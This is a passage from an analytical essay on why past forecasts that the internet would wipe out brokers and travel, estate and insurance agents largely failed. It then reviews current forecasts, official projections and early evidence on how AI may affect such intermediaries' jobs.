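The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent when there are few real cases. It follows from assuming that every possible rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the data. The same assumption gives a range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate.

| Event | k out of 6 | Estimate | 95 percent range |
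|---|---|---|---|
| Halved after about ten years | 0 | 13% | 0–41% |
| Halved after about 25 years, stockbrokers from the employer survey | 1 | 25% | 4–58% |
| Halved after about 25 years, stockbrokers from the household survey | 2 | 38% | 10–71% |
| Lost some of its share of all jobs after about 25 years | 4 | 63% | 29–90% |

A rate of 25 or 38 percent is a reasonable starting point for a forecast that a threatened group of brokers or agents will halve within a generation. But the ranges are so wide that the six cases rule out little more than the possibilities that such a decline is almost certain or almost impossible.

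The uncertainty is larger still, because the formula treats the cases as independent. All six trades were in the same country and faced the same technology and the same recession. If they provide only as much information as three independent cases, then two out of six should be treated as one out of three. The estimate then rises only from 38 to 40 percent, but the range widens to between 7 and 81 percent.

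These trades are not a random sample, either. Forecasters chose them because the web seemed to threaten them, so the rate should not be applied to occupations in general. The list also leaves out some successful forecasts. Press thought that video and music might reach buyers without a shop. Since then, video rental shops have almost vanished and record shops have lost most of their jobs. Adding those two trades would bring the household-survey count to four out of eight and the estimate to 50 percent.

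The score also depends on how broadly one defines a trade. The number of brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange fell by more than three-quarters, while the combined number of stockbrokers and financial advisers rose slightly. Hardly any of the old trades halved when grouped broadly, though many of the narrow specialties within them did.

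## Why the forecasts went wrong

Many people who tried to explain the failed forecasts had only real estate agents in mind. Mark Ridinger, writing for the Potomac Institute, a research group, blamed a misunderstanding of human behaviour, saying that people wanted someone to guide and reassure them and would pay for it. But travel agents did that too, and Ridinger describes them as nearly extinct. A useful explanation has to account for why travel agents and the brokers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange lost more than half their numbers, while the numbers of real estate agents, insurance agents and financial advisers held steady or grew. The figures for advisers are the least certain.

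### One task mistaken for a whole job

One explanation is that an occupation shrinks when computers take over the tasks its customers pay for. A forecaster who watched someone book a flight online saw most of what an ordinary traveller paid a travel agent to do, but watching someone browse houses online showed much less of an estate agent's work, which also includes pricing, negotiating and getting the sale through. Floor brokers fit this explanation well, since they did little except execute trades. Stockbrokers who became advisers fit it too, because they gave up executing trades, which had become free, and lived on giving advice, which clients still paid for.

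In 1995 many people would have said that customers needed estate agents for the listings. Saying now that agents survived because customers would pay for their other work risks circular reasoning, since this became clear only after the listings were free and the agents were still there. A forecaster can avoid this by measuring the tasks beforehand, but the forecast then depends on the measure. Gyourko and Nakahara's commercial brokers spent most of their day on work that earned a much smaller share of the commission. A forecaster would have expected heavy job losses if they counted hours, but few if they counted value. Frey and Osborne did rate tasks in advance, but their ranking of brokers and agents was nearly the reverse of what happened.

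### Rare and expensive decisions

Customers may also keep an intermediary when a purchase is rare, costly or complicated, because they have had no practice and a mistake would be serious. *The Disintermediation That Wasn't* gave six reasons why Baen and Guttery's forecast failed, including that "Houses aren't plane tickets." McCubbrey made the same point with groceries, saying that shoppers will order a branded detergent unseen because every box is alike but want to see tomatoes before buying them.

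Complexity explains only part of why insurance agents survived. Car insurance is a simple product, and many British drivers buy it through comparison sites. American agents still sell a great deal of it, so something other than complexity must have protected them.

The complexity of selling a house doesn't explain the size of the fee either. *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Barwick and Wong, 2019) used listings from eastern Massachusetts to estimate how easily each house would sell, and found no clear discount for sellers of the easier ones. In Australia, Canada and Denmark, buyers commonly manage without an agent of their own. The usual commission in Sweden fell from 5 percent in 2002 to 1.5 percent in 2015, though selling a house there presumably did not become that much simpler. People may want help with a house sale, but that doesn't explain why Americans pay for so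 much of it.

### Who pays, and whether they can stop

A few airlines paid the travel agents, and each could see what it would save by stopping. GAO's *Impact of Changes in the Airline Ticket Distribution Industry* (2003), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that major airlines' distribution costs per booking fell by 44 percent between 1999 and 2002. The airlines also had a motive besides cost. According to *The Travel Agency System Today*, agents' independent advice to passengers about fares and schedules made it harder for an airline to keep its customers to itself. The investment firms that paid floor brokers could likewise send their orders to a computer. A home seller would also save money by going without an agent, but he sells perhaps once a decade and has no bargaining power over agents as a group.

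Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for why the travel agents' trouble began in 1995, before they faced much competition from websites. But the commission cuts alone were not enough to ruin them. In 1999 GAO found that the cuts had saved the airlines as much as $4.3 billion, yet agencies' total revenue was still rising because the remaining agencies were selling other kinds of travel. About 40 percent had started charging fees of $10 to $50 for tickets. Agencies could survive on fees while their customers had few cheaper ways to buy tickets.

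Some agencies also found another source of income. To keep agents' business, the companies that ran the computer systems on which agents booked flights raised their incentive payments by an average of more than 500 percent between 1996 and 2001. Agencies with more than $50 million a year in air sales benefited from these payments and almost doubled their sales after 1995, while sales at agencies with less than $2 million fell by 32 percent.

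Insurance is also a problem for this explanation. Insurers pay the agents' commissions, but the big American insurers were afraid to cut agents off because the agents could take customers to a rival. A travel agent in a city dominated by one airline couldn't make that threat. The explanation works for insurance if it includes the payer's fear of retaliation, but it still fails for financial advisers, whose clients can leave whenever they like but mostly stay.

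### Licences, laws and listings

Real estate and insurance agents need licences, and franchise laws stop most carmakers from selling directly, but most states let anyone sell travel. *The Disintermediation That Wasn't* says that some states had outlawed cheaper kinds of real estate brokerage, either outright or in effect, and describes the National Association of Realtors as good at influencing legislation.

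Floor brokers needed one of a limited number of seats to trade, a tighter restriction than any licence, but this did not save their jobs. The exchange made the rules, and it allowed electronic trading. A legal barrier protects jobs only while whoever controls it wants to protect them. Car dealers can rely on state legislators for that protection, but the floor brokers depended on an exchange that was becoming a public company and competing with electronic markets.

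Control of data seems a weak explanation for why estate agents and travel agents fared differently. Estate agents owned the listing databases, while the reservation systems that travel agents used had belonged to the airlines. American Airlines developed Sabre with IBM, and United had Apollo. A forecaster could have seen this difference in 1995. But brokers later put their listings on public websites, and it did them little harm.

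*Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission* (Grochulski and Wang, 2025) suggests a reason. In its model, brokers get their power from having signed up nearly all the buyers. A seller who avoids brokers will struggle to find a buyer, so his real alternative to paying the commission is to keep the house, and perhaps move out and rent it out. Better websites do not make keeping the house more attractive, so they do not lower the commission.

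In Houston, 96.5 percent of nearly 2.6 million listings between 1997 and 2019 offered the buyer's agent exactly 3 percent. Grochulski and Wang also compared 77 local markets in 2019 and found that commissions were higher where rents were low compared with house prices, which makes becoming a landlord less attractive. That agrees with the model, although cheap and expensive cities differ in many other ways. The model is harder to reconcile with the website in Madison, Wisconsin, where owners found buyers themselves and got as good a price as sellers who used agents.

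### More customers and better tools

Hal Varian and *The Economist* argued in 1996 that richer people pay others to do more for them. Rising wealth probably helped financial advisers, since people had more savings to manage. But Varian's example was the travel agent, and travel agents were already losing jobs in the late 1990s, even as agencies sold more air travel than ever.

Cheaper service doesn't necessarily save jobs either. If computers halve the work in each transaction, the number of transactions must double to keep the same number of people busy. Barwick and Wong cite research showing that the average cost of trading shares fell from 1.2 percent in the mid-1970s to below 0.2 percent in 2000. Trading soared, but floor brokers' work per trade fell even faster. In real estate, by contrast, Americans bought about as many homes in 2018 as in 2000, but the Realtors' association had 79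 percent more members.

Adopting new technology may help a firm survive, but it can also reduce the number of people the firm needs. A popular explanation for why some trades survived is that they adopted the technology and used it better than their challengers. Estate agents did adopt websites, virtual tours and mobile phones, and INSEAD Knowledge attributed the losses of publishers and record labels to a complacency that kept them from seeing what the web could do. But travel agents had been booking by computer since the 1970s, before most small businesses owned one. The New York Stock Exchange adopted electronic trading and did well, but its floor brokers lost their jobs as a result.

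### How easy entry fills a trade

Most of these explanations deal with whether customers still want an agent. The number of agents is a separate matter, and the best evidence on it comes from Hsieh and Moretti (2002), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, the study that Dubner and Levitt drew on. David Autor, in *Applied Competitive Analysis*, a lecture note for economics students at MIT, reduces the argument to one line:

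pay per agent = (house price × houses sold × 0.06) ÷ number of agents

If house prices double while the number of sales and the commission rate stay the same, each agent at first earns twice as much. More people then become agents until the job pays no better than the alternatives. Home sellers gain nothing from the new agents, because those agents do not compete by charging less. Autor compares this influx to people queuing for free money until the wait is hardly worth it.

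Hsieh and Moretti tested this by following 282 metropolitan areas over time. They used only the differences in housing costs that came from land prices, because a bigger or better house might take more work to sell. *The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh 2005) illustrates the result with rounded figures for two cities. The last column shows these figures multiplied out at 6 percent.

| City and year | House price | Houses sold per agent | Commission per agent |
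|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1980 | $100,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1980 | $100,000 | 7 | $42,000 |
| Boston, 1990 | $200,000 | 3.3 | $39,600 |
| Minneapolis, 1990 | $100,000 | 6.6 | $39,600 |

Boston's agents each sold almost as many houses as Minneapolis's until Boston's prices doubled. Likewise, across the 282 areas, where land became more expensive, a larger share of people worked as agents, each agent sold fewer houses per hour, and agents' real wages did not change. Agents spent the extra time looking for clients, using cold calls, free pumpkins and notepads with their picture on them. Hsieh estimated that this wasted $8.2 billion in 1990, about half of everything agents earned.

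Agents in expensive cities might instead be giving better service. Hsieh and Moretti could not rule this out completely, but buyers there spent only slightly longer searching, and houses sold faster.

*Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu, 2022) repeated the test with data from 1996 to 2021. Where house prices were 10 percent higher, agents earned about 3 percent more, but other workers also earned about 2 percent more. New agents therefore competed away most, but not quite all, of the gain from higher prices. Agents also earned roughly 10 percent more per hour than similar workers in the same city, perhaps because their income is uncertain.

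The same thing happens when a website saves agents time but the commission doesn't change. Baen and Guttery's forecast of fewer agents depended on their forecast that the commission would fall by about two-fifths. Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, simulated halving Greater Boston's commission rate and found that each agent would sell 73 percent more houses. If total sales stayed the same, there would be about 42 percent fewer agents, enough for the old forecasts to have come true on the lenient reading.

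The process ran in reverse for travel agents. Their trade was also easy to enter, and for years they too earned a percentage of the price. Airlines' payments to them fell by almost half between 1997 and 2001, and agents left the trade. Easy entry can't explain why the two trades fared differently unless we also know why one lost its commission and the other kept it. Easy entry has little to do with floor brokers, because the exchange limited their numbers.

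A headcount can also exaggerate how much work is left for agents. In eastern Massachusetts, Barwick and Wong found that the median agent handled one transaction a year, while the busiest tenth took part in 81 percent of sales.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

The forecasters may only have been early. Trading floors emptied years after people first expected it, and lenders dropped many of their appraisals twenty years later than one banker had predicted. But there are more estate and insurance agents now than when the web began three decades ago, so it is hard to say the forecasters got even the direction right. A forecast without a deadline also can't be refuted. And being early doesn't explain why travel agencies shrank within ten years and estate agencies did not, so the other explanations are still needed.

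Impatience doesn't explain all the forecasters' errors, because some changes came faster than experts expected. McCubbrey's panel of travel experts had expected online agencies and the airlines' own sales, including those by telephone, to take 26 percent of the market in 2002. McCubbrey and Taylor later cited an estimate of 28 percent for online sales alone, and GAO found that the share of airline tickets booked online rose from 7 percent in 1999 to 30 percent in 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made a larger error in the same direction when it projected slight growth for travel agents just before their numbers collapsed.

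### Comparing the explanations

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each explanation, applied to each occupation, leads to what actually happened.

| Explanation | Travel agents (fell) | Floor brokers (fell) | Real estate agents (grew) | Insurance agents (grew) | Financial advisers (grew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task mistaken for the job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rare or complicated purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
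| Payer able to stop paying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Licences, laws and data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rising demand | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Adopting the technology | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy entry | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Right direction, wrong date | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far |

Rising demand and the adoption of technology are the weakest explanations, because both should have saved travel agents and didn't. Legal protection matters only in particular trades, above all car dealing. The top two explanations hold up, along with a narrower role for payment and ease of entry. The kind of work seems to decide whether customers still want an intermediary. How intermediaries are paid and how easily others can enter the trade then affect how many people can make a living from it. Travel agents lost their simplest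 work and their commission within a few years of each other, while estate agents kept most of both.

The top two rows are identical, so these five occupations cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. With only five cases, an explanation could also fit by chance. One made up by tossing a coin for each occupation would have a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all five, and among eight such explanations there would be a 22 percent chance that at least one did. If one miss is allowed, the chance that at least one of the eight fits rises to 81 percent. The real explanations are not random, but people thought of most of them after seeing some of the results, and the word "partly" allows generous scoring.

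Another explanation that fits all five trades is easy to make up. Perhaps intermediaries do well when they earn a percentage of something that is getting more expensive. Estate agents, insurance agents and many advisers take a percentage of houses, premiums or investments, which have all become more expensive. Travel agents lost their percentage, and floor brokers worked in a market where the price of a trade was collapsing. This explanation may well be part of the truth, but percentage fees might have survived because those trades were strong for other reasons. Wholesalers also keep a steady share of growing sales, yet their headcount has barely moved.

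### Whether anyone could have known

Not everyone in 1995 thought the travel agents' decline was inevitable, though it looks that way in hindsight. That year FlightGlobal imagined a 2005 in which travel agents had gone online, cut their labour costs and used their knowledge of customers to control 95 percent of airline bookings. It called this every airline executive's nightmare and said it "could still become reality". If it had, those advantages would now seem to explain the agents' success. Hindsight can also mislead about why agents survived. *The Disintermediation That Wasn't* was written near the top of a housing boom, when it gave its six reasons for the estate agents' survival. Those reasons would have looked foolish by 2012, when estate agents' offices had lost a third of their jobs.

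A fairer test uses an explanation that someone wrote down beforehand, as McCubbrey's panel did by June 1998. McCubbrey asked its members to rank four methods of selling air travel, from 1 for the best placed to 4 for the worst, for simple or complex trips and customers who travelled rarely or often. The table gives the average ranks of three of these methods. The fourth, direct sales by the reservation systems, came last every time.

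| Kind of trip | Travel agents | Airlines' direct sales | Online agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, rare | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.27 |
| Complex, frequent | 1.00 | 2.47 | 3.20 |
| Simple, rare | 1.93 | 1.40 | 3.07 |
| Simple, frequent | 2.60 | 1.93 | 2.40 |

Travel agents' average rank of 1.00 for complex trips means that every panel member who answered put them first, however often the customer travelled. For simple trips, agents ranked second when the customer travelled rarely and third when the customer travelled often. The panel therefore thought that complexity mattered more than rarity, but the five occupations are too few to test that distinction.

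Applying this ranking to other trades in 1998 would have produced fairly accurate forecasts. Share orders are simple and frequent, so the people who took them were at risk. House sales and retirement planning are complex, so estate agents and advisers were safer. The ranking would have placed car insurance among the exposed trades, which was right for Britain but wrong for the United States. The idea was already known, since Malone and colleagues had argued in 1986 that electronic markets would suit products that are easy to describe.

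The ranking has weaknesses as evidence of foresight. Several panel members worked for travel agencies and may have rated their own business too highly. McCubbrey and Taylor judged in 2005 that the ranking had proved accurate, but only on anecdotal evidence. The ranking also put online agencies well behind travel agents for people who seldom flew and wanted a simple trip, but by 2002 the online agencies were winning many of these customers. McCubbrey had also asked the panel about possible surprises. The panel suggested software that would manage a traveller's bookings and a new kind of wholesaler that would buy seats from the airlines in bulk. Neither became important in the years that followed.

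The ranking also couldn't show how many jobs would be lost, because that depended on how much of each trade's income came from simple work. That information was available for travel agencies at the time, since air tickets made up more than half of their sales in 2000. Estate agents charge one fee for everything, so there was no such figure for them.

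## What is now forecast for brokers and advisers, and what has happened so far

Most current forecasts about AI and jobs cover office work in general, so readers have to work out whether they include insurance agents or stockbrokers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He gave a size and a deadline, which few forecasters of the 1990s did. But it is hard to tell whether "entry-level white-collar jobs" includes older real estate agents who work on commission.

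Jim Farley, the head of Ford, went further that summer and said AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. His forecast has the earliest deadline, August 2027, but it is about tasks rather than jobs. Computers took over placing share orders long ago, and many of the people who used to take those orders became advisers.

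Economists have generally expected less. Researchers at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers if firms adopted it widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), multiplied two estimates. About 20 percent of the economy's work was exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of that within ten years:

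0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or just under 5 percent of all work.

Both inputs date from 2023 and early 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since, so the result is probably too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about the use of AI at work instead of jobs. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. Use could rise that much whether no brokers lost work or a great many did.

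The piece that deals most directly with middlemen is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026 as a memo written from June 2028. In the memo, AI agents constantly compare prices, so travel sites, insurers and financial advisers lose the customers who used to stay out of habit. The commission of a home buyer's agent falls from between 2.5 and 3 percent to less than 1 percent. On a $400,000 house, that would be a drop from at least $10,000 to under $4,000. A cut that deep would probably drive out many real estate agents, because the trade is so easy to enter and leave. Citrini called the memo a scenario, not a prediction, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

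| Forecaster | What changes | Size | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half | By 2030 | "Could" |
| Farley | White-collar workers | Half | None | Flat statement |
| Suleyman | Tasks done at a computer | Most | August 2027 | Flat statement |
| Goldman Sachs | Workers displaced | 6–7 percent | About ten years | If firms adopt AI widely |
| Acemoglu | Work that firms automate | About 5 percent | Ten years | Central estimate |
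| Citrini | Commission of a buyer's agent | Down by 60 percent or more | June 2028 | "Scenario" |

### The official projections of August 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is still the main source of headcount forecasts for each trade. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The table gives the bureau's figures for brokers, advisers and the people who support their work. The real estate and securities figures come from WageDex, which republishes the bureau's data.

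| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales agents | 572,600 | +3% |
| Real estate sales agents | 420,900 (2024) | +1.7% |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | 514,500 (2024) | +1.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | 299,400 | +1% |
| Loan officers | 283,000 | +1% |
| Real estate brokers | 103,500 | +0.8% |
| Travel agents | 61,500 | 0% |
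| Insurance underwriters | 125,600 | −4% |
| Claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators | 389,700 | −6% |

The bureau projects that every occupation in the table will grow more slowly than total employment, and so make up a smaller share of American jobs. Its forecasts were higher a year earlier, when it projected growth of 3 percent for real estate brokers and sales agents and for securities sales agents, and 10 percent for financial advisers.

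The steepest forecast falls are among people who assess risks and claims. Software can now estimate an insurance payment from photographs of the damage, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*. The bureau expects the number of people who appraise damaged cars to fall by 9 percent, though more floods and fires could create some work for adjusters. Underwriters, who decide whether to accept insurance applications, face a similar problem. An earlier edition of the bureau's *Insurance Underwriters* projected their number to fall by only 2 percent.

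O*NET OnLine also shows falling employment for clerks who support brokers, including brokerage clerks, loan clerks and insurance claims clerks, and for bank tellers. Insurance companies and agencies employed 459,420 sales agents in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 508,370 adjusters, underwriters and claims clerks. An insurance office could therefore lose many of its staff while its agents stay.

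Hecker made a similar split for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2001 and was badly wrong about travel agents. The bureau is again assuming that customers will want a person's advice. According to its *Loan Officers*, software may handle the whole assessment of a simple consumer loan, but an officer still guides the borrower through the application. A bank might need fewer officers if that is all they do for such loans.

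The bureau's projections cannot show whether Amodei is right, because they assume that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology will advance at its historical pace. The first assumption means they could never show 10 or 20 percent of workers without jobs. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the bureau's method would project higher output and unchanged employment. The bureau has no data on which industries will gain most and considers guesses about it "highly speculative". It warns that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

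### Measuring exposure

With its projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure to AI, from low to very high. It combines five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation. The other two use records of what people have asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do, matched to tasks in the O*NET database. The bureau ranks the occupations on each source, takes the median rank for each of the two kinds of source, and groups occupations with similar results.

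Because these are ranks, an occupation can move up simply because AI does less of the work in other occupations. The three theoretical sources reflect what AI could do by mid-2023 at the latest. All five sources treat a job as a set of separate tasks and leave out bottlenecks, such as a buyer who will not sign for a house until somebody has walked round it with him. The bureau says that high exposure is not a forecast of job losses, and the same caution applied to Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates.

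Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), by Kiran Tomlinson and four colleagues, listed personal financial advisers, brokerage clerks and travel ticket clerks among the 40 occupations whose work best matched what people used Copilot for. The researchers could tell that people were asking for help with the kind of work advisers do, but not whether those people would otherwise have paid an adviser. Many may have been advisers themselves.

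### What the products do

Insurify, an American car insurance comparison site, launched an app inside ChatGPT in early February 2026. Drivers can describe their car and driving record in ordinary language, see estimated prices from different companies, and then go to Insurify's own site to buy. Insurify is a licensed insurance agency paid by insurers, so a driver who buys this way has swapped a local agent for an online one, as British drivers did when they moved to comparison sites.

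Travel companies have been trying to sell through chatbots for longer, and OpenAI has changed its plans several times. In March 2023, Expedia and Kayak were among the first companies to offer ChatGPT plug-ins, but OpenAI closed the plug-in system about a year later. In January 2025 it launched Operator, which could use a travel website for a customer and hand back control for payment. OpenAI shut Operator that August, after building the same ability into ChatGPT. Booking.com and Expedia then launched apps inside ChatGPT in October. OpenAI had also begun letting shoppers pay some merchants within the chat, but in March 2026 it handed payment back to the merchants.

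These products mostly find a trip and then send the traveller to an online agency, so they threaten travel agents less than they threaten the search engines that used to send travellers there. An AI system that books directly with airlines and hotels would be a more serious rival to Expedia, but someone would have to be responsible for its mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

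Human agents can use the same tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thinks AI may help travel agents with paperwork and marketing. Whether that saves jobs depends on how many more trips each agent can sell.

A general chatbot can suggest repairs to a house seller, write the advertisement, compare recent sales that the seller supplies and explain an offer. In most places the seller still needs a broker to put the house in the shared listing database, although some brokers will do only that for a flat fee. Zillow's app in ChatGPT, which launched in October 2025, shows buyers homes that fit a description and sends them to Zillow to arrange a visit, usually with an agent. Zillow and the agents make their money at that step, and neither tool has removed it.

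The best-documented AI systems in financial advice are tools for advisers. Morgan Stanley, a bank with thousands of advisers, introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in 2023. It answers advisers' questions from a library of about 100,000 research documents, and OpenAI says that 98 percent of the bank's adviser teams have used it. A second tool takes notes at client meetings and drafts the follow-up email. Altruist, which holds accounts for independent advisers, added a tax planner to its Hazel assistant in February 2026. The planner reads a client's tax return and account statements and suggests ways to lower the client's taxes, work that might have taken an adviser hours.

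Anyone can also ask a chatbot where to invest and usually get a sensible general answer. But OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 barred people from using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional was involved. The company was plainly reluctant to take on an adviser's legal duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects many people to keep human advisers for complicated investments, and retiring baby boomers and their heirs to need more advice, but it projects hardly any growth in the number of advisers.

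### When agents deal with agents

Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning and two other economists consider a more radical change in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. Shahidi and his co-authors ask what happens when an AI agent can find sellers, compare them, bargain and enforce the deal at almost no cost. In 1995, Benjamin and Wigand started from the same fall in costs, but the newer paper focuses more on how people and firms would respond.

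Customers weigh the effort an AI agent saves them against any loss in the quality of the decision. A traveller should use an agent that saves her two hours, worth $60 to her, even if it picks a flight worth $20 less to her than the one she would have chosen. A home buyer should not use one that saves him 100 hours, worth $3,000 to him, but bargains so badly that he pays $8,000, or 2 percent, too much for a $400,000 house. As agents get better at bargaining, that loss shrinks, and using one starts to make sense for houses as well as flights. Home buyers might be slow to notice the change because they buy so rarely.

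The paper distinguishes agents that a platform provides from those that customers bring to any platform. A travel website has some reason to make its agent recommend the hotels that pay it most. A customer's own agent could search every site, but the sites may block it. Firms that control listings or bookings could therefore keep much of their power, even if nobody visits their pages any more.

Making transactions easier also creates new problems. If applying for a flat takes no effort, every tenant's software agent may apply for every flat, and landlords will have to find another way to tell who is serious. Sellers may hide charges where agents don't look. Shahidi and his co-authors also think agents could make new kinds of markets practical, because software can ask people about their preferences in far more detail than a form can. They leave the overall effect on welfare open and do not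 forecast how many brokers will lose their jobs.

Microsoft researchers tested some of this in 2025 with a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so they would have been bad at buying houses. Answering quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering something better. Newer models than those tested may well shop more carefully.

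### The falls in share prices

Investors reacted sharply to some of these products. In four days in February 2026, they sold shares in one group of intermediaries after another.

| Date | Intermediaries | What prompted the selling | Approximate fall that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Insurance brokers | Insurify's app | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Gallagher 10%, Aon 9% |
| 10 February | Wealth managers | Altruist's tax planner | Raymond James 9%, LPL 8%, Schwab 7% |
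| 11 February | Commercial property firms | No single product | Cushman & Wakefield 14%, CBRE 12%, JLL 12% |
| 12 February | Freight brokers | A small company's claims for its software | C.H. Robinson 15% |

The products only loosely matched the businesses of the companies whose shares fell. Insurify's app helps people insure their cars, while Aon and Willis Towers Watson mainly arrange cover for large businesses. Altruist sells its tax planner to advisers. Freight brokers' shares fell after Algorhythm Holdings, which used to make karaoke machines, said its software let customers handle three or four times as much freight without hiring anyone.

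The next month, by contrast, shares in online travel companies rose on reports that OpenAI was retreating from payments inside ChatGPT. Investors had evidently worried that these companies would lose bookings to ChatGPT as well as searches.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it can fall even if no jobs are lost and rise even if many staff are dismissed. For example, a brokerage with $100 million in revenue, $60 million in staff costs and $20 million in other costs makes a profit of $20 million. If AI forces it to cut its fees by 10 percent, its profit halves even if it keeps all its staff. If AI instead lets it dismiss half its staff and keep its fees, its profit rises to $50 million.

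The size of a fall in share price is also ambiguous. A 10 percent drop might mean that investors are sure the company will earn 10 percent less forever, or that they see a one-in-ten chance it will earn nothing. Most American real estate agents are self-employed, so no share price directly reflects their fortunes. The February falls are decent evidence that investors began to take AI seriously as a threat to brokers' fees, but very little evidence about how many brokers there will be.

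### Jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, provides the best-known evidence of job losses. It follows millions of workers through monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and compares occupations with high and low exposure to AI, allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a drop in sales. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

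The timing allows other explanations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates steeply and just before technology companies began to undo their pandemic hiring. Controlling for shocks to each firm removes some of these effects, but not if firms that are short of money always stop hiring junior staff first. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, whose measure of exposure the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers by early 2026, but they did find signs that fewer young people were being hired into those occupations.

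Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab used the household survey to measure how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with earlier periods, including the arrival of the internet. In October 2025 they reported that the mix was changing only slightly faster than before, and that the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release. A test like this would detect an upheaval across the economy but could easily miss the loss of 20,000 travel agents.

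For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including financial advisers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time on average. The effect on pay and hours through 2024 was close to zero, and the economists could rule out an average change of more than about 1 percent. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and Danish employers may be slower than American ones to cut jobs.

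More recent American figures are worse. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople led the decline. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health industry, the fall was 1.6 percent. But leaving out a growing occupation makes the rest look worse, and a fairer comparison would also leave out one that shrank for reasons unrelated to AI.

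The figures for brokers and advisers conflict. The bureau's projections tables show 8 percent fewer financial advisers in 2025 than in 2024, and 7 percent fewer real estate brokers, down from 111,300 to 103,500. But the household survey shows 8 percent more full-time financial advisers in 2025 than in 2023. A one-year change in the projections tables is weak evidence of a trend.

Employment at real estate offices fell by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mortgage rates more than doubled in 2022, and home sales dropped much further than jobs did. The slump in sales is enough to explain the job losses without AI, even though the decline in jobs began soon after ChatGPT's release.

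The losses may also have stopped, at least on payrolls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.849 million payroll jobs in the whole real estate industry in October 2026, almost the same as three months earlier, and put the industry's unemployment rate at 2.2 percent. The job count includes property managers and office clerks but leaves out self-employed agents, and ADP's payroll records leave them out too. If AI were already taking customers from estate agents, the first sign would be agents selling fewer houses, and neither source would show most of the damage.

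## Setting a probability for a present forecast

Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is too broad to test on brokers, so it has to be narrowed to one occupation. For insurance sales agents, the question is whether the United States will have fewer than 286,300 of them in 2035, half the number in 2025. Setting a probability takes six steps: specify the claim and its source, find a base rate, list what differs from the old cases, adjust by stated amounts, compare the result with other forecasts, and decide in advance what would change the probability.

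### Fixing the claim

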